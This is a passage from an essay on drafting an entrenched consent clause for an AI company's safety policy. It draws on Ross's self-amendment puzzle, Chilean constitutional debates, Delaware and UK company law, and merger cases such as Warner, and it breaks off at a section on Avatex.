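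A clause can also fail if it restricts only one of the people or bodies that could make the change. Twomey imagines an emergency law that lets a minister alter any statute by order. The minister uses it to abolish the Legislative Council, and section 6 does not apply because Parliament did not make the order. Twomey expects a court would read the minister's power narrowly to prevent this. Similarly, if clause 9 restricted only the board, the board could authorise the chief executive to revise the policy, and a company should not rely on a court to prevent that.

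### A model clause for the example company

This replacement for clause 9 uses those lessons:

> Clause 9.
>
> (1) A loosening of this policy, or any change to this clause, has no effect unless the board, the trust and the safety committee have each agreed to it in writing.
>
> (2) Paragraph (1) applies no matter who makes the loosening or change, and whether they do it by repeal, amendment, suspension, waiver, reinterpretation, a new policy or a new procedure.
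>
> (3) The company will give the trust and the committee 30 days' notice before anyone takes any of these steps, or less if both agree. If either body objects that a step needs its agreement, the step has no effect until that body withdraws the objection or a court rejects it.

Paragraph (1) names the clause itself and covers "any change" to it, not only changes that loosen it. A new edition that repeats clause 9 word for word and loosens nothing would need notice but no consent.

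In paragraph (2), "a new procedure" covers what Perry calls undercutting. One of his examples is a fast track for urgent decisions, which a board could create for "urgent updates" while leaving clause 9 in place, unused. "Reinterpretation" is the hardest word to apply, because everyone who uses a policy has to interpret it. The directors would be reinterpreting clause 4 if they resolved that "substantial help" meant only complete instructions. Staff who judged under the existing test that a particular model gave no such help would not be reinterpreting the clause, though a biased judgment could have the same result.

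In the New South Wales case, the Council members had time to sue partly by luck, because a bill needs royal assent after both houses have passed it. A board resolution can take effect as soon as the directors vote, so paragraph (3) sets a notice period that gives the trust time to object and, if it can, to go to court. The drawbacks are that the committee could delay a harmless change by objecting to it, and that an urgent new safeguard has to wait 30 days unless both bodies agree to a shorter period.

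The table shows how the clause, on its wording, would deal with eight attempts by the four directors.

| First step | Second step | Does the clause stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete clause 9 | Amend clause 4 | Yes. The first step needs three consents. |
| Suspend clause 9 for 90 days | Amend clause 4 during that time | Yes. A suspension is a change to clause 9. |
| Adopt a new policy without clause 9 | Withdraw the old policy | Yes. The new policy removes clause 9, so it needs three consents. |
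| Let the chief executive make "urgent updates" | The chief executive amends clause 4 | Yes. This is a new procedure, and it does not matter who uses it. |
| Narrow the meaning of "substantial help" | Release the model | Yes, if the trust or the committee finds out and objects. |
| Replace two members of the safety committee | Ask for all three consents | Only in part. The committee now agrees, but the trust can still refuse. |
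| Merge into a company with no such policy | The new company releases the model | Probably not. The new company never adopted clause 9. |
| Amend the bylaws to let the board revise any policy by majority vote | Delete clause 9 | Probably not, if the board can amend the bylaws alone. Bylaws rank above a policy. |

Each "yes" assumes that the clause binds the board. The four directors could delete clause 9 and repeat Gavan Duffy's argument, applied to boards instead of legislatures. The majority in the New South Wales case could answer him with section 5, but the example company has nothing above its policy that requires the board to follow clause 9. It would need to put the clause in a document that the board cannot change alone, such as the charter.

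## Whether a rule can govern its own amendment

The rewritten clause 9 sets the procedure for its own amendment. Alf Ross objected that no rule can do this without contradiction, and both sides at the example company could try to use his argument. The trust might argue that clause 9 can never authorise its own repeal, so any repeal is void, while the four directors might argue that the words protecting clause 9 are meaningless, so an ordinary vote can delete it. Neither argument is likely to succeed, but the reasons they would fail help to show who has the power to change a rule.

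Ross gave the fullest version of his argument in the journal *Mind* in 1969, using article 88, the amendment clause of Denmark's 1953 constitution, as his example. This puzzle is separate from the better-known "Ross's paradox", in which an order to post a letter seems, by the ordinary rules of logic, to imply an order to post it or burn it. Ratti (2019) discusses both puzzles in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights*.

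### The puzzle in five steps

Suber, in *Self-Application*, restates the puzzle as a deduction. Here it is with a two-thirds vote as condition 1 and a simple majority as condition 2:

1. Under a constitution's amendment clause, a change to the constitution is valid if it meets condition 1, and only then.
2. A legislator proposes a replacement clause, under which a change is valid if it meets condition 2, and only then.
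3. Two-thirds of the legislature vote for the replacement, which meets condition 1.
4. The replacement clause is therefore valid.
5. So a change to the constitution is valid if it meets condition 2, and only then.

The conclusion contradicts the clause that the deduction started from, because a change with 60 per cent support is valid under the new clause but invalid under the old one. A conclusion cannot follow from consistent premises if it contradicts one of them. Ross believed that existing law makes new law valid through deductions of this kind, so he concluded that the old clause could not have made the new one valid.

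*El puzle de Ross y el problema constitucional chileno* (Pardo Álvarez, 2017) describes two of Ross's examples of the problem. In the first, a mother orders her daughter to stop obeying her. If the daughter stops because of the order, she is still obeying. In the second, an absolute monarch grants his country a free constitution. If the constitution is binding only because the monarch commands it, he is still an absolute monarch.

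A higher rule governs how most laws are amended. A minister's powers come from a statute, and the legislature's power to pass statutes comes from the constitution. But this chain has to end at a rule that no higher authority enacted. Either nobody can change that rule, or it has to authorise its own replacement.

Ross also argued that a sentence that refers to itself has no meaning. In "This very statement is false", the words "this very statement" refer to a sentence that contains those same words, which refer to the sentence again, and so on without end. An amendment clause is part of the constitution it applies to, so it refers partly to itself, and according to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross considered it meaningless to that extent. In paragraph (1) of clause 9, this would remove the words "or any change to this clause" and leave the rest.

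The argument about meaning covers more cases than the five steps do. The steps produce a contradiction only if the new clause conflicts with the old one, but a ban on self-reference would stop a clause from authorising even a harmless edit to itself.

It is also the weaker argument. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered it with sentences such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section". Readers can tell what this covers because it refers to the rest of the section as well as to itself. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right, and reports that Ross then narrowed his ban to sentences that refer only to themselves. Pardo Álvarez gives the example of article 7 of Chile's Civil Code, which requires laws to be published in the official gazette. Article 7 is itself a law, yet people understand it. Like Hart's sentence, clause 9 can be understood because it covers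 more than itself, applying to loosenings of the whole policy as well as to its own amendment.

A drafter who still worries about self-reference can instead use two clauses that protect each other. In *The See-Saw Method*, Suber finds no paradox when two amendment procedures can each change the other.

### Ross's unwritten rule

Ross concluded that an amendment clause can be replaced, but that the new clause gets its authority from an unwritten rule above the constitution, not from the clause it replaces. This rule requires people to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", then to obey the successor, and so on. The amendment doesn't change the unwritten rule, so the new clause doesn't contradict the rule that makes it valid.

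The solution has a serious drawback because it depends on an unwritten rule that nobody enacted and nobody can ever change. If someone could change it, Ross would need another rule above it to explain how. So the written amendment clause is not the highest rule in the system, although it looked like it was. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that Ross's only reason to believe in the unwritten rule is that it removes the contradiction. That might be a good reason to make such a law, but it is not evidence that one exists.

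Ratti is more sympathetic. Ratti argues that without a rule outside the legal system, each change to a clause at the top of that system ends the legal order and starts a new one. If that is true, many countries have changed legal orders without anyone noticing, while their courts and officials carried on as before.

Even if Ross's rule exists, it would not help a body with consent rights. The rule transfers authority to whatever successor the present authority names, and it does not require that successor to keep anyone's veto.

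### The reply that the clauses apply at different times

Hart's main reply to the five steps was that people must use the original procedure until they replace it, and the new procedure after that. *¿Son válidas las modificaciones al capítulo de reforma constitucional?* (Henríquez Viñas and Lambeth Vicent, 2015) sets out a more detailed version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. It is true at one moment that people can amend the constitution only by the old procedure, and true at a later moment that they can amend it only by the new one. Both statements can be true because they are about different moments.

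The philosopher Eugenio Bulygin approached the puzzle by asking what the word "constitution" refers to. In Ratti's summary, Bulygin distinguishes the constitution before the amendment from the constitution after it, and the clause in each governs only that constitution. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) traces the puzzle to basic logic, which cannot represent terms whose meaning varies over time.

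Ross was not persuaded. He agreed that the law contains no conflict once the new clause has replaced the old one, but asked why the new clause replaces the old, and answered that their contents contradict each other. Pardo Álvarez thinks this answer means the puzzle still stands on Ross's own terms, because contradictory statements do not become consistent over time. If the new law's validity is deduced from the old law's, the date on which each clause takes effect is irrelevant.

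Ratti's more practical objection is that the reply assumes the new clause replaces the old one. This happens only if the new clause expressly repeals the old, or if the legal system has a rule that later law prevails. Otherwise both clauses are in force after the vote, and they conflict. In a company, if all three bodies agreed to a new clause 9 and nobody repealed the old one, a later board could argue about which applied, so the new text should state that it replaces the old.

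The time reply works better when the original clause includes the time limit. Suppose step 1 began "Until the legislature replaces this clause by a two-thirds vote…". The old clause would then not cover what happens after its replacement, so the conclusion would not contradict it. Most amendment clauses have no such words, but lawyers ordinarily read a law as being in force until someone repeals it. Ross's own solution has the same structure, since it adds an unwritten rule above the constitution that people must obey one authority "until" it names another. Hart's version differs in putting the "until" in the written clause. Ross can still object that this clause refers to itself, but that objection relies on his weaker argument.

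Ross held that the highest authority could not have enacted the rules that give it its powers. Norbert Hoerster, a German legal philosopher, agreed, but thought the explanation had nothing to do with self-reference. He argued that a legislature must have authority before it can enact anything, so it can't have given itself that authority. This argument is about how a legislature starts, and it doesn't stop an existing legislature from changing its rules. It doesn't answer the five steps by itself either, so Hoerster relied on time for that, as Hart and Raz did.

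### The reply that law depends on acceptance

Suber accepts that the contradiction is real and that the time reply fails, but rejects Ross's assumption that legal change works by deduction. Hart had also doubted this assumption, since a legislature that passes a law is not drawing a conclusion from premises. Suber adds that if every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, each would need an endless series of earlier laws, which no legal system has, so no law would be valid.

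Suber, building on Hart's work, argues that law ultimately depends on the people it governs accepting it and officials applying it. On this view, if people and officials accept a new amendment clause, it is valid even though it contradicts the old one. Raz took a similar view of first constitutions. He thought they were law because they belonged to a legal system that worked in practice, which people could confirm only later.

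The best evidence that a rule can govern its own amendment comes from the American states. Suber found that by 1990, 47 of them had amended their own amendment clauses, many more than once, though nobody had ever amended Article V of the federal constitution. No court had struck down any of the state changes, and no losing party had even argued that they were contradictory. No court had squarely rejected that objection either, because nobody had raised it, even though opponents of the amendments had every reason to look for legal arguments.

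The states' record shows that the trust can't rely on Ross. To hold that clause 9 could never authorise its own repeal, a court would have to adopt a theory that the states have ignored in practice. It would also have to treat clause 9 as permanent, even if the board, the trust and the committee all wanted to change it. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) argues that law can tolerate paradox but not a rule that nobody can ever change, and that courts typically approve changes to rules written to be permanent.

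The argument about meaning would not help the four directors either, because the courts enforced New South Wales's section 7A even though it referred to itself.

The acceptance view has a drawback for consenting bodies, because it can also validate a change that broke the rules. Suber allows that an amendment made by the wrong procedure can become law if people and officials accept it, though they are much less likely to accept such an amendment. If the board deleted clause 9 without the required consents, and the staff, the shareholders and the trust all treated the new policy as binding, the deletion might become valid despite the missing consents. This is another reason for the trust to object at once.

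### The Chilean debate

Lawyers in Chile used the puzzle in a dispute about replacing the constitution that the military government had introduced in 1980. Chapter XV governed amendments. Amending most chapters required a three-fifths vote of the sitting members of each house of Congress, but amending some, including chapter XV itself, required two-thirds.

In October 2015 President Michelle Bachelet proposed replacing Chile's constitution in stages. Congress would first amend the existing constitution, by a two-thirds vote, to include rules for making a new one. The Congress elected in 2017 would then decide, by a three-fifths vote, whether a committee of both houses, a mixed convention or a constituent assembly would draft it. It could also let voters choose among the three.

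Henríquez Viñas and Lambeth Vicent concluded that Congress could validly change the amendment rules by following those rules. They found Hart's reply about time convincing, and pointed out that article 127, itself in chapter XV, set a specific majority for amending that chapter.

The Spanish legal philosopher José Juan Moreso had argued the opposite. He held that the people who make a constitution reserve the amending power for the body they name, and that this body cannot hand the power to another. He thought such a change would be invalid, but that courts might still apply it and a new line of valid law could begin from it. Henríquez Viñas and Lambeth Vicent answered that it depends on the constitution whether the power can be transferred, and that Chile's allowed it. The Derecho UC law faculty paper *Apuntes constituyentes reforma y reemplazo de la Constitución XV* interprets Ross as ruling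 out such changes.

Pardo Álvarez thinks both sides expected too much of the puzzle. Ross used the unwritten rule to explain how a change at the top of a legal system happens. He wasn't advising judges to strike such changes down. So whether the puzzle has a solution doesn't settle whether an amendment is valid.

Part of this debate closely resembles a two-step removal. The lawyers Ernesto Riffo and Pablo Contreras argued that Congress could add the procedure for a new constitution as a new chapter XVI, and that three-fifths would be enough because adding a chapter did not amend chapter XV. Pardo Álvarez agreed that three-fifths was enough, but pointed out that if this was because the new chapter left chapter XV unchanged, then chapter XV still applied in full. Nothing done under the new chapter could lawfully override it.

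The trust could use the same reasoning. Suppose the four directors add a clause 12 that lets the chief executive make "urgent updates" to the policy, and say they need no consent because clause 12 doesn't change clause 9. If they are right, clause 9 still applies to every urgent update, and an update that loosens the policy needs three consents. If clause 12 exempts urgent updates from clause 9, it does change clause 9. The rewritten clause already covers new procedures, but this argument could also help a trust whose consent rule doesn't mention them.

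Chile's 2022 constitutional amendment is an example of the five steps. President Gabriel Boric signed it on 19 August, and Diario Oficial published it as *Modifica quórums de reforma de la Constitución Política de la República* (2022). It changed article 127 so that any constitutional amendment needs four-sevenths of the sitting members of each house, about 57 per cent. The old rule required two-thirds for a change to chapter XV, which includes article 127, so Congress needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the new threshold.

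Before this change, just over a third of the members of either house could block an amendment to chapter XV. Afterwards, it took more than three-sevenths. A minority between those two sizes therefore lost its veto, and only a new amendment could restore it.

A trust could give up its veto in the same way. Hart distinguished a "self-embracing" power, which its holder can use to limit or end that power, from a "continuing" power, which its holder cannot give away. Clause 9 makes the trust's veto self-embracing, so if the trustees agree to a version that leaves them out, later trustees have no veto. Trustees who are willing to allow a temporary exception should therefore agree to amend clause 4 with an end date and refuse any change to clause 9.

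### Charters, board policies and trust deeds

Ross's puzzle is hardest to escape for the highest rule in a legal system. Ross's logic would also stop a lower rule from authorising its own amendment, but the lower rule doesn't need to do so because, as Suber points out in *The Dilemma*, a higher rule can always change it.

A company's charter is a lower rule in this sense. Suppose a Delaware charter requires 80 per cent of the votes for certain changes, and shareholders use an 80 per cent vote to reduce the figure to 60. There is no contradiction, because their power to amend the charter comes from the state's company statute, which is consistent with either figure and stays the same after the vote. The legislature can in turn amend the statute under the state constitution. Ross's puzzle would appear only in the constitution's own amendment clause.

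A board policy ranks below the statute and the charter, which give the directors their general power to run the company. The directors adopted the safety policy under that power. When four of them vote to delete clause 9, they rely on the same power and not on clause 9, so they aren't using a rule to abolish itself. The lack of a paradox hurts the trust, because the directors have a source of authority other than the clause.

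The trust must instead show that the directors have validly limited their general power. Hart's distinction describes this dispute better than Ross's puzzle does. The four directors, borrowing Gavan Duffy's argument, will say that the board's power is continuing. The trust will say that the power is self-embracing, so a board can bind its successors. Which side is right depends on what company law and the charter allow, not on logic.

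A trust deed, the document that sets up a trust, comes closer to Ross's case. Trustees can usually amend their deed only under its own amendment clause. If they use that clause to change the clause itself, they resemble the legislators in the five steps. But the deed has legal force only because courts and legislatures recognise trusts. That higher rule stays the same when the trustees change the deed, which removes the contradiction.

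The remaining question is whether the people who set up the trust intended the trustees to be able to change the amendment clause. This question is easier to answer for contracts. Suber explains that the parties can replace even a clause that forbids revocation, because the contract's authority comes from their agreement and they can make a new one. Trustees did not necessarily write the deed, and the people who did may no longer have any say, so the trustees' agreement alone may not be enough. The deed should therefore state whether anyone can change its amendment clause and whose consent they need.

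## Choosing a document the board cannot change alone

Clause 9 needs to be in a document that four directors can't change alone. The table lists the layers of a Delaware company from lowest to highest. The contract and the trust appear before the statute but aren't part of the ranking.

| Layer | Who can change it, and by what vote | Does the law protect a consent rule in it from repeal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
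| Safety policy or board resolution | A majority of the directors at a valid meeting | No |
| Bylaws | The shareholders, and also the board if the charter allows it | No |
| Charter | The board proposes, then holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. A class whose special rights would suffer votes separately. | Yes for larger votes and for the special rights of a class. Not for the consent of a body that holds no shares. |
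| Shareholder contract | The parties, by agreement | The company can't cancel it alone, but the charter prevails over it |
| Outside trust | Whoever the trust deed names | Only as far as the deed does. The deed binds the trustees, not the company. |
| Statute | The state legislature | The company can't change it, but the legislature can |

### Policies and bylaws

Under section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can act for the board unless the charter or bylaws require more votes. A policy is neither, so even if it required six votes out of seven, four directors could change it. If the bylaws set the quorum at a third of the directors, the lowest the law allows, three of the seven could hold a valid meeting and two of them could delete clause 9.

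A more basic problem is that section 141(a) gives the management of the company's "business and affairs" to the board, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. It makes no exception for policies or bylaws. If the four directors argue that one board can't bind the next, section 141(a) supports their argument against a clause in a policy but weakens it against a clause in the charter.

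The example company's safety committee consists of three outsiders, so it can't be a board committee, whose members must be directors under section 141(c). A board resolution can ask for the safety committee's advice but can't delegate the board's powers to it. The charter can give it some of those powers under section 141(a), along with the matching duties. Its members might then face lawsuits as directors do, although section 102(b)(7) lets the charter limit their liability for damages as it can for directors.

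Moving clause 9 up to the bylaws would achieve little. Section 109 of the Delaware Code gives shareholders the power to amend bylaws once the company has received payment for stock. The charter can also give directors this power, without taking it from the shareholders. If the example company's charter does this, four directors can delete a bylaw as easily as a policy. If it doesn't, the directors need the shareholders' help, but an ordinary shareholder vote could still remove the clause even if the board, the trust and the committee all objected.

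### Charter amendments and class votes

Changing the charter requires both the board and the shareholders. Under section 242(b)(1) of the Delaware Code, the board first adopts a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, and the company files it with the state. Because the majority is counted from all outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no. At the example company, an amendment needs more than 50 million of the ordinary shareholders' 100 million votes. If only 60 million votes were cast, more than five-sixths of them would have to be in favor.

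This stops the four directors from acting alone, but it doesn't yet give the trust a veto. The ordinary shareholders might help the directors remove a clause that delays a profitable release.

Section 242(b)(2) can supply the veto. It gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" to its disadvantage, even if the charter doesn't mention such a vote. Suppose the charter turns the trust's special share into a Class S share whose holder can refuse any loosening of the safety policy. Deleting that right would hurt the class, so the statute provides double entrenchment by requiring the approval of the trust, which holds the only Class S share.

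The wording of the charter matters because the courts read "special rights" narrowly. In 2022, Fox Corporation's board proposed a charter amendment to protect its officers from claims for damages over careless decisions. Fox's Class A shares have no vote on most matters, and Delaware's Supreme Court held that section 242(b)(2) did not give them a separate vote on this amendment, because the ability to bring such claims was an attribute of the stock, not a special right of Class A. A general sentence in the charter, such as "the company will not loosen its safety policy without the trust's consent", might also not count as a special right, so the drafter should write the veto into the terms of the Class S share.

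The number of shares in the class needs protection too. By default, the class votes separately on any increase in its authorised number of shares, but a charter can drop that vote and leave the decision to a majority of all the voting stock. The example company's charter should authorise one Class S share and keep the class vote. Otherwise the ordinary shareholders could approve more Class S shares and let a friendly investor outvote the trust.

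### Larger votes that protect themselves

Section 242(b)(4) guards against two-step removal. Where a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, nobody can alter or repeal that requirement "except by such greater vote". This protection applies automatically; Hungary's four-fifths clause had no equivalent. Suppose the charter requires six of the seven directors to approve any loosening of the safety policy. Four directors can't first lower the threshold to four, because that change also needs six votes.

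The subsection covers larger votes by these groups:

- the board of directors, or the governing body of a corporation without stock;
- the holders of any class or series of shares;
- the members of a corporation without stock;
- the holders of any other securities that carry votes.

The safety committee belongs to none of these groups. Its consent is a separate approval from a body that has no vote, not a "greater number or proportion" of a vote that the statute already requires. So section 242(b)(4) doesn't cover the consent of a body that holds no shares. It may or may not cover the trust's veto, since a court would have to decide whether a class vote that the statute doesn't require counts as a "greater" one. The trust can rely on section 242(b)(2) instead.

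The committee could still ask for a sentence in the charter that protects its veto, as the rewritten clause 9 does in the policy, but that sentence may not hold up. The directors would argue that section 242 lists the approvals an amendment needs, and that a charter can't add an outsider to the list. The committee would cite section 102(b)(1), which lets a charter limit the powers of the company, its directors and its shareholders in any way not contrary to Delaware law. It could also cite section 102(d), which lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body". The committee's argument is reasonable, but a company can avoid the dispute by giving the committee its own share, in a separate class with a special right like the trust's.

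Section 242(b)(4) also protects only requirements in the charter. If the company put the six-director rule in its bylaws, whoever could amend the bylaws could remove the rule through the usual amendment procedure.

### Entrenched articles in the United Kingdom

The British equivalent of a charter is a company's articles. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains that a company can normally alter them by special resolution, which takes three-quarters of the votes. Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets the articles set a stricter procedure for provisions that they specify. Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a provision that nobody can amend without a third party's consent. A British company could therefore entrench the safety committee's veto without giving the committee a share. The drafter should list the entrenching article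 itself among the specified provisions, since section 22 protects only those provisions.

But under section 22(3) of the British law, as set out in *A company's constitution* (2017), an entrenched provision can still be amended if all the members (shareholders) agree, or if a court with the power to alter the articles orders it. A trust that holds one share can therefore block the first route, which a committee without shares can't do. Unanimous agreement is nearly impossible in a company with thousands of shareholders, but a parent company that is its subsidiary's only shareholder can agree to the change alone.

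As Parliament enacted it, section 22(2) also lets a company create an entrenched provision only when it is formed, or later if every member agrees. That would favour founders who decide early, before they have many investors to persuade.

Section 630(5) of the same Act stops a majority from removing class rights in two steps. Suppose the articles let the company vary the trust's rights only with the trust's written consent. A majority might first change that procedure to an ordinary shareholder vote, then use that vote to cancel the rights. Section 630(5) treats changing the procedure, or inserting a new one, as a variation of the rights, so the first step needs the trust's consent too. Delaware law reaches a similar result less directly, because the trust would have to show under section 242(b)(2) that changing the procedure harmed its special rights.

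### The Moelis case and contracts with shareholders

A contract looks like an attractive alternative to a charter amendment because the board can sign it without a shareholder vote but can't later cancel it alone. From 2023 to 2026, Delaware's courts and legislature dealt with a contract of this kind.

When the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. According to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, the agreement included rights to approve board actions, and the bank disclosed its terms in the prospectus. A pension fund that had owned shares since 2014 sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, held provisions of the agreement invalid because they interfered with the board's power under section 141(a).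 The legislature responded by enacting section 122(18) later that year, and DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) notes how swiftly it acted.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 20 January 2026, because the fund had sued nearly ten years after the signing. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that the court applied a three-year limit and cancelled a $6 million award of lawyers' fees. The Court of Chancery had treated the provisions as void, and a void act can be challenged no matter how much time has passed. The Supreme Court called them voidable, so a challenger who waits too long can lose the right to object. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, describe the test as whether the company had any lawful means of adopting such terms, even if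 the one it chose was invalid. Section 141(a) points to a lawful means, since it lets a charter limit the board.

Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court reversed without deciding whether the provisions were valid or addressing the substance of the new statute. A company signing a consent contract today should therefore rely on section 122(18), not on the reversal.

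Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code applies "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It lets a company contract with current or prospective shareholders, or beneficial owners of shares, and promise not to take certain actions unless named "persons or bodies" approve. The board sets the minimum consideration the company must receive in return. The persons or bodies whose approval is needed don't have to own shares. So the trust, which holds a share, could sign a contract that requires the company to get both the trust's approval and the safety committee's. A contract between the company and the committee alone would fall outside the section, and the four directors could challenge it with the reasoning the Court of Chancery used in 2024.

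Even a contract that fits the section has weaknesses as a home for clause 9.

The parties to a contract can change it. If the board and the trust agree to drop the committee's veto, the committee may have no say because it never signed the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court's order in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* describes a similar change. Certain holders of interests in BRP, an insurance broker, had the right to approve some company actions in advance. BRP and the majority holder then agreed that BRP could act without this consent if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interest of the company and its shareholders.

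The charter also prevails over the contract. A promise is unenforceable to the extent that it is "contrary to the certificate of incorporation", so the directors might have another two-step way to remove the veto, first amending the charter to forbid outside vetoes over the safety policy and then loosening the policy. Merely repeating in the charter that the board has power over the policy would not be enough, because the section expressly does not treat that as a conflict. An outright ban might work, though the trust could sue over it if the company had also promised not to propose one. The directors would still need more than 50 million shareholder votes to pass the amendment.

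The section leaves the remedy to the law that governs the contract, and a court might award money to the trust. The harm from a slightly looser rule about biological weapons would be very hard to price, so the contract should let the trust ask for an order stopping the change.

### When the legislature changes the rule

Section 122(18) made outside vetoes easier to create. The Delaware legislature can also remove a protection that companies relied on, as it did in its law on public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Some AI developers chose this form to show that they would not put profit above everything else.

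The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013) created the public benefit corporation and made the status hard to give up. Two-thirds of the shares of each class had to approve the change, including classes that normally had no vote. The legislature loosened the rule in 2015, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015) records, and the version in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2019) required only two-thirds of the voting stock as a whole. In July 2020 the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* repealed the special majority, leaving the ordinary rule for charter amendments. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) summarise the result as a majority of the outstanding shares to adopt the status or give it up.

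The last column shows what each version would have required if the example company had been a public benefit corporation that wanted to stop being one.

| In force from | Vote to become one | Vote to stop being one | At the example company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2013 | 90 per cent of each class | Two-thirds of each class | About 66.7 million votes and the trust's share |
| August 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | About 66.7 million votes |
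| July 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock | Just over 50 million votes |

The 2015 change would have hurt the trust most. Under the 2013 Act, the trust's single share was a class, so nobody could end the company's status without the trust's vote. The legislature removed this veto two years later, without any action by the board or shareholders. There was a respectable case for both reforms, since they also made it easier for ordinary companies to take on a public purpose. But a company that had relied on the statute lost its protection, which it would have kept if it had copied the two-thirds requirement into its own charter. After 2020 that requirement exceeded the statutory vote, so section 242(b)(4) would have prevented a simple majority from changing it.

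The Delaware Constitution makes the statute harder to change, but that didn't prevent any of this. It requires two-thirds of all the members of each house to pass a general incorporation law, and the 2013 Act records that it passed with that majority.

Elon Musk's company xAI gave up a similar status in Nevada, where it had incorporated as a benefit corporation with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of this commitment and a published report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relied on reporting by CNBC, describes state records showing that xAI ended the status in May 2024. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the public benefit form, although the change had been in a public register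 the whole time. A company that wants outsiders to notice an amendment should promise to announce it, rather than expect them to check the filings.

### Moving clause 9 into the charter

The example company could copy its whole safety policy into the charter, but then even small edits would need a shareholder vote, and the company would probably revise its policy less often than it should. It is better to move only the consent rule and leave the policy where it is:

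> Article 12.
>
> (1) A loosening of the safety policy, or any change to this article, has no effect unless the board, the holder of the Class S share and the holder of the Class C share have each agreed to it in writing.
>
> (2) The consent rights in paragraph (1) are special rights of the Class S share and the Class C share. The company may issue only one share of each class.
>
> (3) "Safety policy" means the policy that the board adopted on 1 June 2026, with any later changes that comply with this article.

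The trust holds the Class S share. A small nonprofit holds the Class C share and must vote it as a majority of the safety committee decides. Paragraph (3) is included because section 102(d) requires a charter to set out clearly how an outside document affects it. Paragraphs (4) and (5) would contain the rest of the rewritten clause 9, which covers the forms a change can take and the 30 days' notice.

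The same four directors can still propose to delete the consent rule, and can still win that vote 4–3. After that they need:

- more than 50 million of the ordinary shareholders' 100 million votes;
- the trust's Class S share;
- the Class C share, and so two of the three committee members.

If any of these refuses, article 12 stays in force, and so does clause 4 unless the trust and the committee agree to loosen it. The directors can't use the bylaws to override the article, because under section 109(b) a bylaw cannot conflict with the charter. They could use the bylaws this way when the rule was in a policy.

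Repealing the rule is now harder than loosening the policy. Both need the agreement of the board, the trust and the committee, but repeal also needs the ordinary shareholders. The shareholders can also block an improvement to article 12 that everyone else wants, so the article should stay short and leave the detail to the policy. The company needs a shareholder majority to adopt the article too, and founders will find that easier to get while they still hold most of the votes.

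Article 12 is much safer from amendment than clause 9 was. But section 242 covers only amendments, and other sections of the statute govern mergers, which can replace the charter altogether.

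## Blocking removal by merger, share conversion or relocation

The four directors could try to get round article 12 by merging the company into a new one whose charter leaves it out. Section 251 of the Delaware Code, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* (2024), lets two or more Delaware companies combine into one with the approval of the board and a majority of the voting stock. Unlike section 242, section 251 gives no class a separate vote unless the charter does.

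Delaware judges treat the two sections as independent. If a company meets the requirements of the section it uses, a court won't add the requirements of another section that leads to the same result. Lawyers call this the doctrine of independent legal significance, and Hogan Lovells' *Court of Chancery Rules That Supermajority Voting Provision Did Not Apply* traces it to *Keller v. Wilson & Co.* The doctrine lets companies know in advance which approvals a deal needs. It also means that a veto over action under one section may not prevent the same result under another.

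The leading cases are about preferred shares, which often carry vetoes and rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends or for payment if the company closes. The investors were protecting money rather than safety, but their vetoes were in charters, as the trust's would be.

### Warner: a veto over amendments

In 1989 Time was taking over Warner, another media company. It bought about half of Warner's ordinary shares for cash and then proposed to merge one of its subsidiaries into Warner. BHC, a company controlled by Chris-Craft Industries, held all of Warner's Series B preferred shares, which the merger would replace with new preferred shares in Time.

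Warner's charter required the consent of two-thirds of the Series B shares before the company could "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that harmed them. Another clause required a two-thirds vote of preferred shareholders to "alter or change any rights" of the preferred stock to their disadvantage. For the purposes of the case, Warner accepted that the swap would harm BHC and that the merger would change Warner's charter.

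BHC still had no vote. In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Allen (1989), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, distinguished the share swap from the charter amendment. The swap caused the harm, and it would happen under section 251 whether or not anyone amended the charter. Removing the old shares from the charter afterwards was a formality.

The words "alter or change" didn't help BHC either. They closely followed section 242(b)(2), which doesn't apply to mergers, and Allen thought expert drafters would have chosen different words if they had wanted to cover mergers. The drafters had also written a separate clause on mergers, which gave BHC a vote only if other shares would rank above the new shares it received. Allen admitted that this reading left the "alter or change" clause with very little effect.

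Article 12 has the same weakness that made BHC lose. It requires the trust's consent to "any change to this article", and the directors would argue that a merger leaves the article unchanged and ends the company that had it.

### Avatex: six more words

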